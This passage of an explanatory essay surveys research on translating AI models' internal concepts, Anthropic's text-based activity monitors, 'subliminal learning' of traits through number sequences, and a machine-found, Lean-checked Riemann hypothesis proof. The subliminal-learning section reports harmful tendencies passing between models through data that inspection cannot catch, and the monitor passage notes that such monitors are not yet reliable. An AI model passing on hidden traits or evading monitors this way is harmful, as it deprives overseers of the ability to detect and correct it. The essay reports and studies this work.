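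Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They say this may seem true while machines are catching up with people, but a machine that surpasses us must know things we don't. Research on chess gives this some support. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength.

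Another objection is that we could describe any machine concept in ordinary words, even if it took a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but think it would be as awkward as never being able to say "house". This seems right, although a short word, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", helps only those who already know what it means.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tried the idea on a language model, Google's Gemma. They added one new word at a time and adjusted only the numbers that represent it inside the model, until asking for an answer described by that word produced, say, a single sentence or a piece of flattery. On average, the seven new words moved the model's answers 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

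The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. It had been given no descriptions of them, but it could often produce one. To check a description, the researchers substituted it for the new word in the request and looked at whether the answers changed in the same way. The longer descriptions produced 83 per cent of the intended change on average, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39 per cent.

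Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. This makes little sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from about 43 sentences to 16. When they tried it on Gemini, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Both models respond to the word in a similar way that people don't share, as Wittgenstein's readers imagine lions would.

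A translation can therefore pass a test on machines without people learning anything from it. The experiment measured whether the descriptions worked on models, but not whether a person who read them would understand the new words.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

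People can translate some of what goes on in an artificial mind without understanding how it works, as we have always done with each other. But we can usually count on other people to use words as we do, while a fluent translation of a model's activity may hide alien content of the kind Cappelen and Dever describe. A translator can test the translation by changing the activity and seeing whether the model behaves as we would expect from the translation.

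### Traits that spread through numbers

One AI system can also affect another in ways that a human reader can't detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and his colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

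Training a model on numbers generated by a model with harmful tendencies could also pass on those tendencies, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They could not find the trait by having models inspect the data. When they showed a model the sequences as text, without training it on them, it did not acquire the trait.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model. Numbers from one company's model did not usually affect another company's model. Cloud and his colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two networks start with the same internal settings, a small enough step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher in general, and will usually bring it closer. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher on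 other subjects too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA reduces the computing power needed to train a model by leaving its original settings unchanged and learning a limited correction to add to them. In their experiments on openly available models, traits passed on best when the correction was neither too small nor too large, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Changing the opening instructions could also remove the effect. One student model named wolves about 9 per cent of the time before training. After training, it did so 50 per cent of the time when given the same instructions as in training, but only 13 per cent when given none.

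These results make it less likely that traits often spread this way. The paper's title may be too sweeping, since Cloud and his colleagues also found the effect in small networks for recognising handwritten digits, which they had trained in full. Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI trains the models on which the effect had been most reliable.

This is an extreme case of success that depends on a shared makeup. The student did more than copy, since it talked about its favourite animal in conversations that had nothing to do with numbers. But it was trained rather than taught, because it gained no knowledge that it could use or question, and the sequences gave it no reason to prefer owls. Two aliens of the same kind might influence each other in a similar way while a human who recorded every signal saw only lists of numbers.

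### Accepting a proof before understanding it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and there was no version for people to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

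Lean's users certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code ran without errors, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the reasoning. Two of these programs came with proofs that they could not accept an invalid proof.

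None of this required anyone to follow the argument. The mathematicians were like Juba and Sudan's Bob, who can check an answer that he could never have found, except that they had written the statement and knew exactly what it meant. So people and machine could agree completely that the theorem was true while most of the people had little idea why. The theorem could now be common ground among mathematicians by Stalnaker's definition, but that did very little to help them understand the proof.

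Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition about four times as long. The shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to understand, just as a compressed message is not the easiest to learn from.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that both versions of the proof passed his checks. He also offers a guide, written with the help of several AI systems, that aims to present the original proof in the style number theorists are used to. By 22 November the draft had 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen unproved intermediate claims and listed what remained to be written. Explaining the proof will take far longer than checking it, which took about a day.

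Nothing suggests that humans couldn't understand the ideas. The proof uses published results that number theorists already know, and Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Unlike the chess child with the checkmate, a reader who had mastered the proof could say which steps would still work for a related problem.

Organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now want authors to show this kind of understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers worry that such authors won't be able to explain their results, answer basic questions or say what to study next. For the 2027 conference, they therefore require a video of an author explaining each paper. They also limit authors to five submissions each, but the STOC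 list still has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

A video is a better test of understanding than a correct proof, because the author has to decide what matters and put it in an order others can follow. It is still fairly easy to pass, since an author could read out an explanation written by an AI system and would struggle only when someone in the audience asked what happens if one of the assumptions fails.
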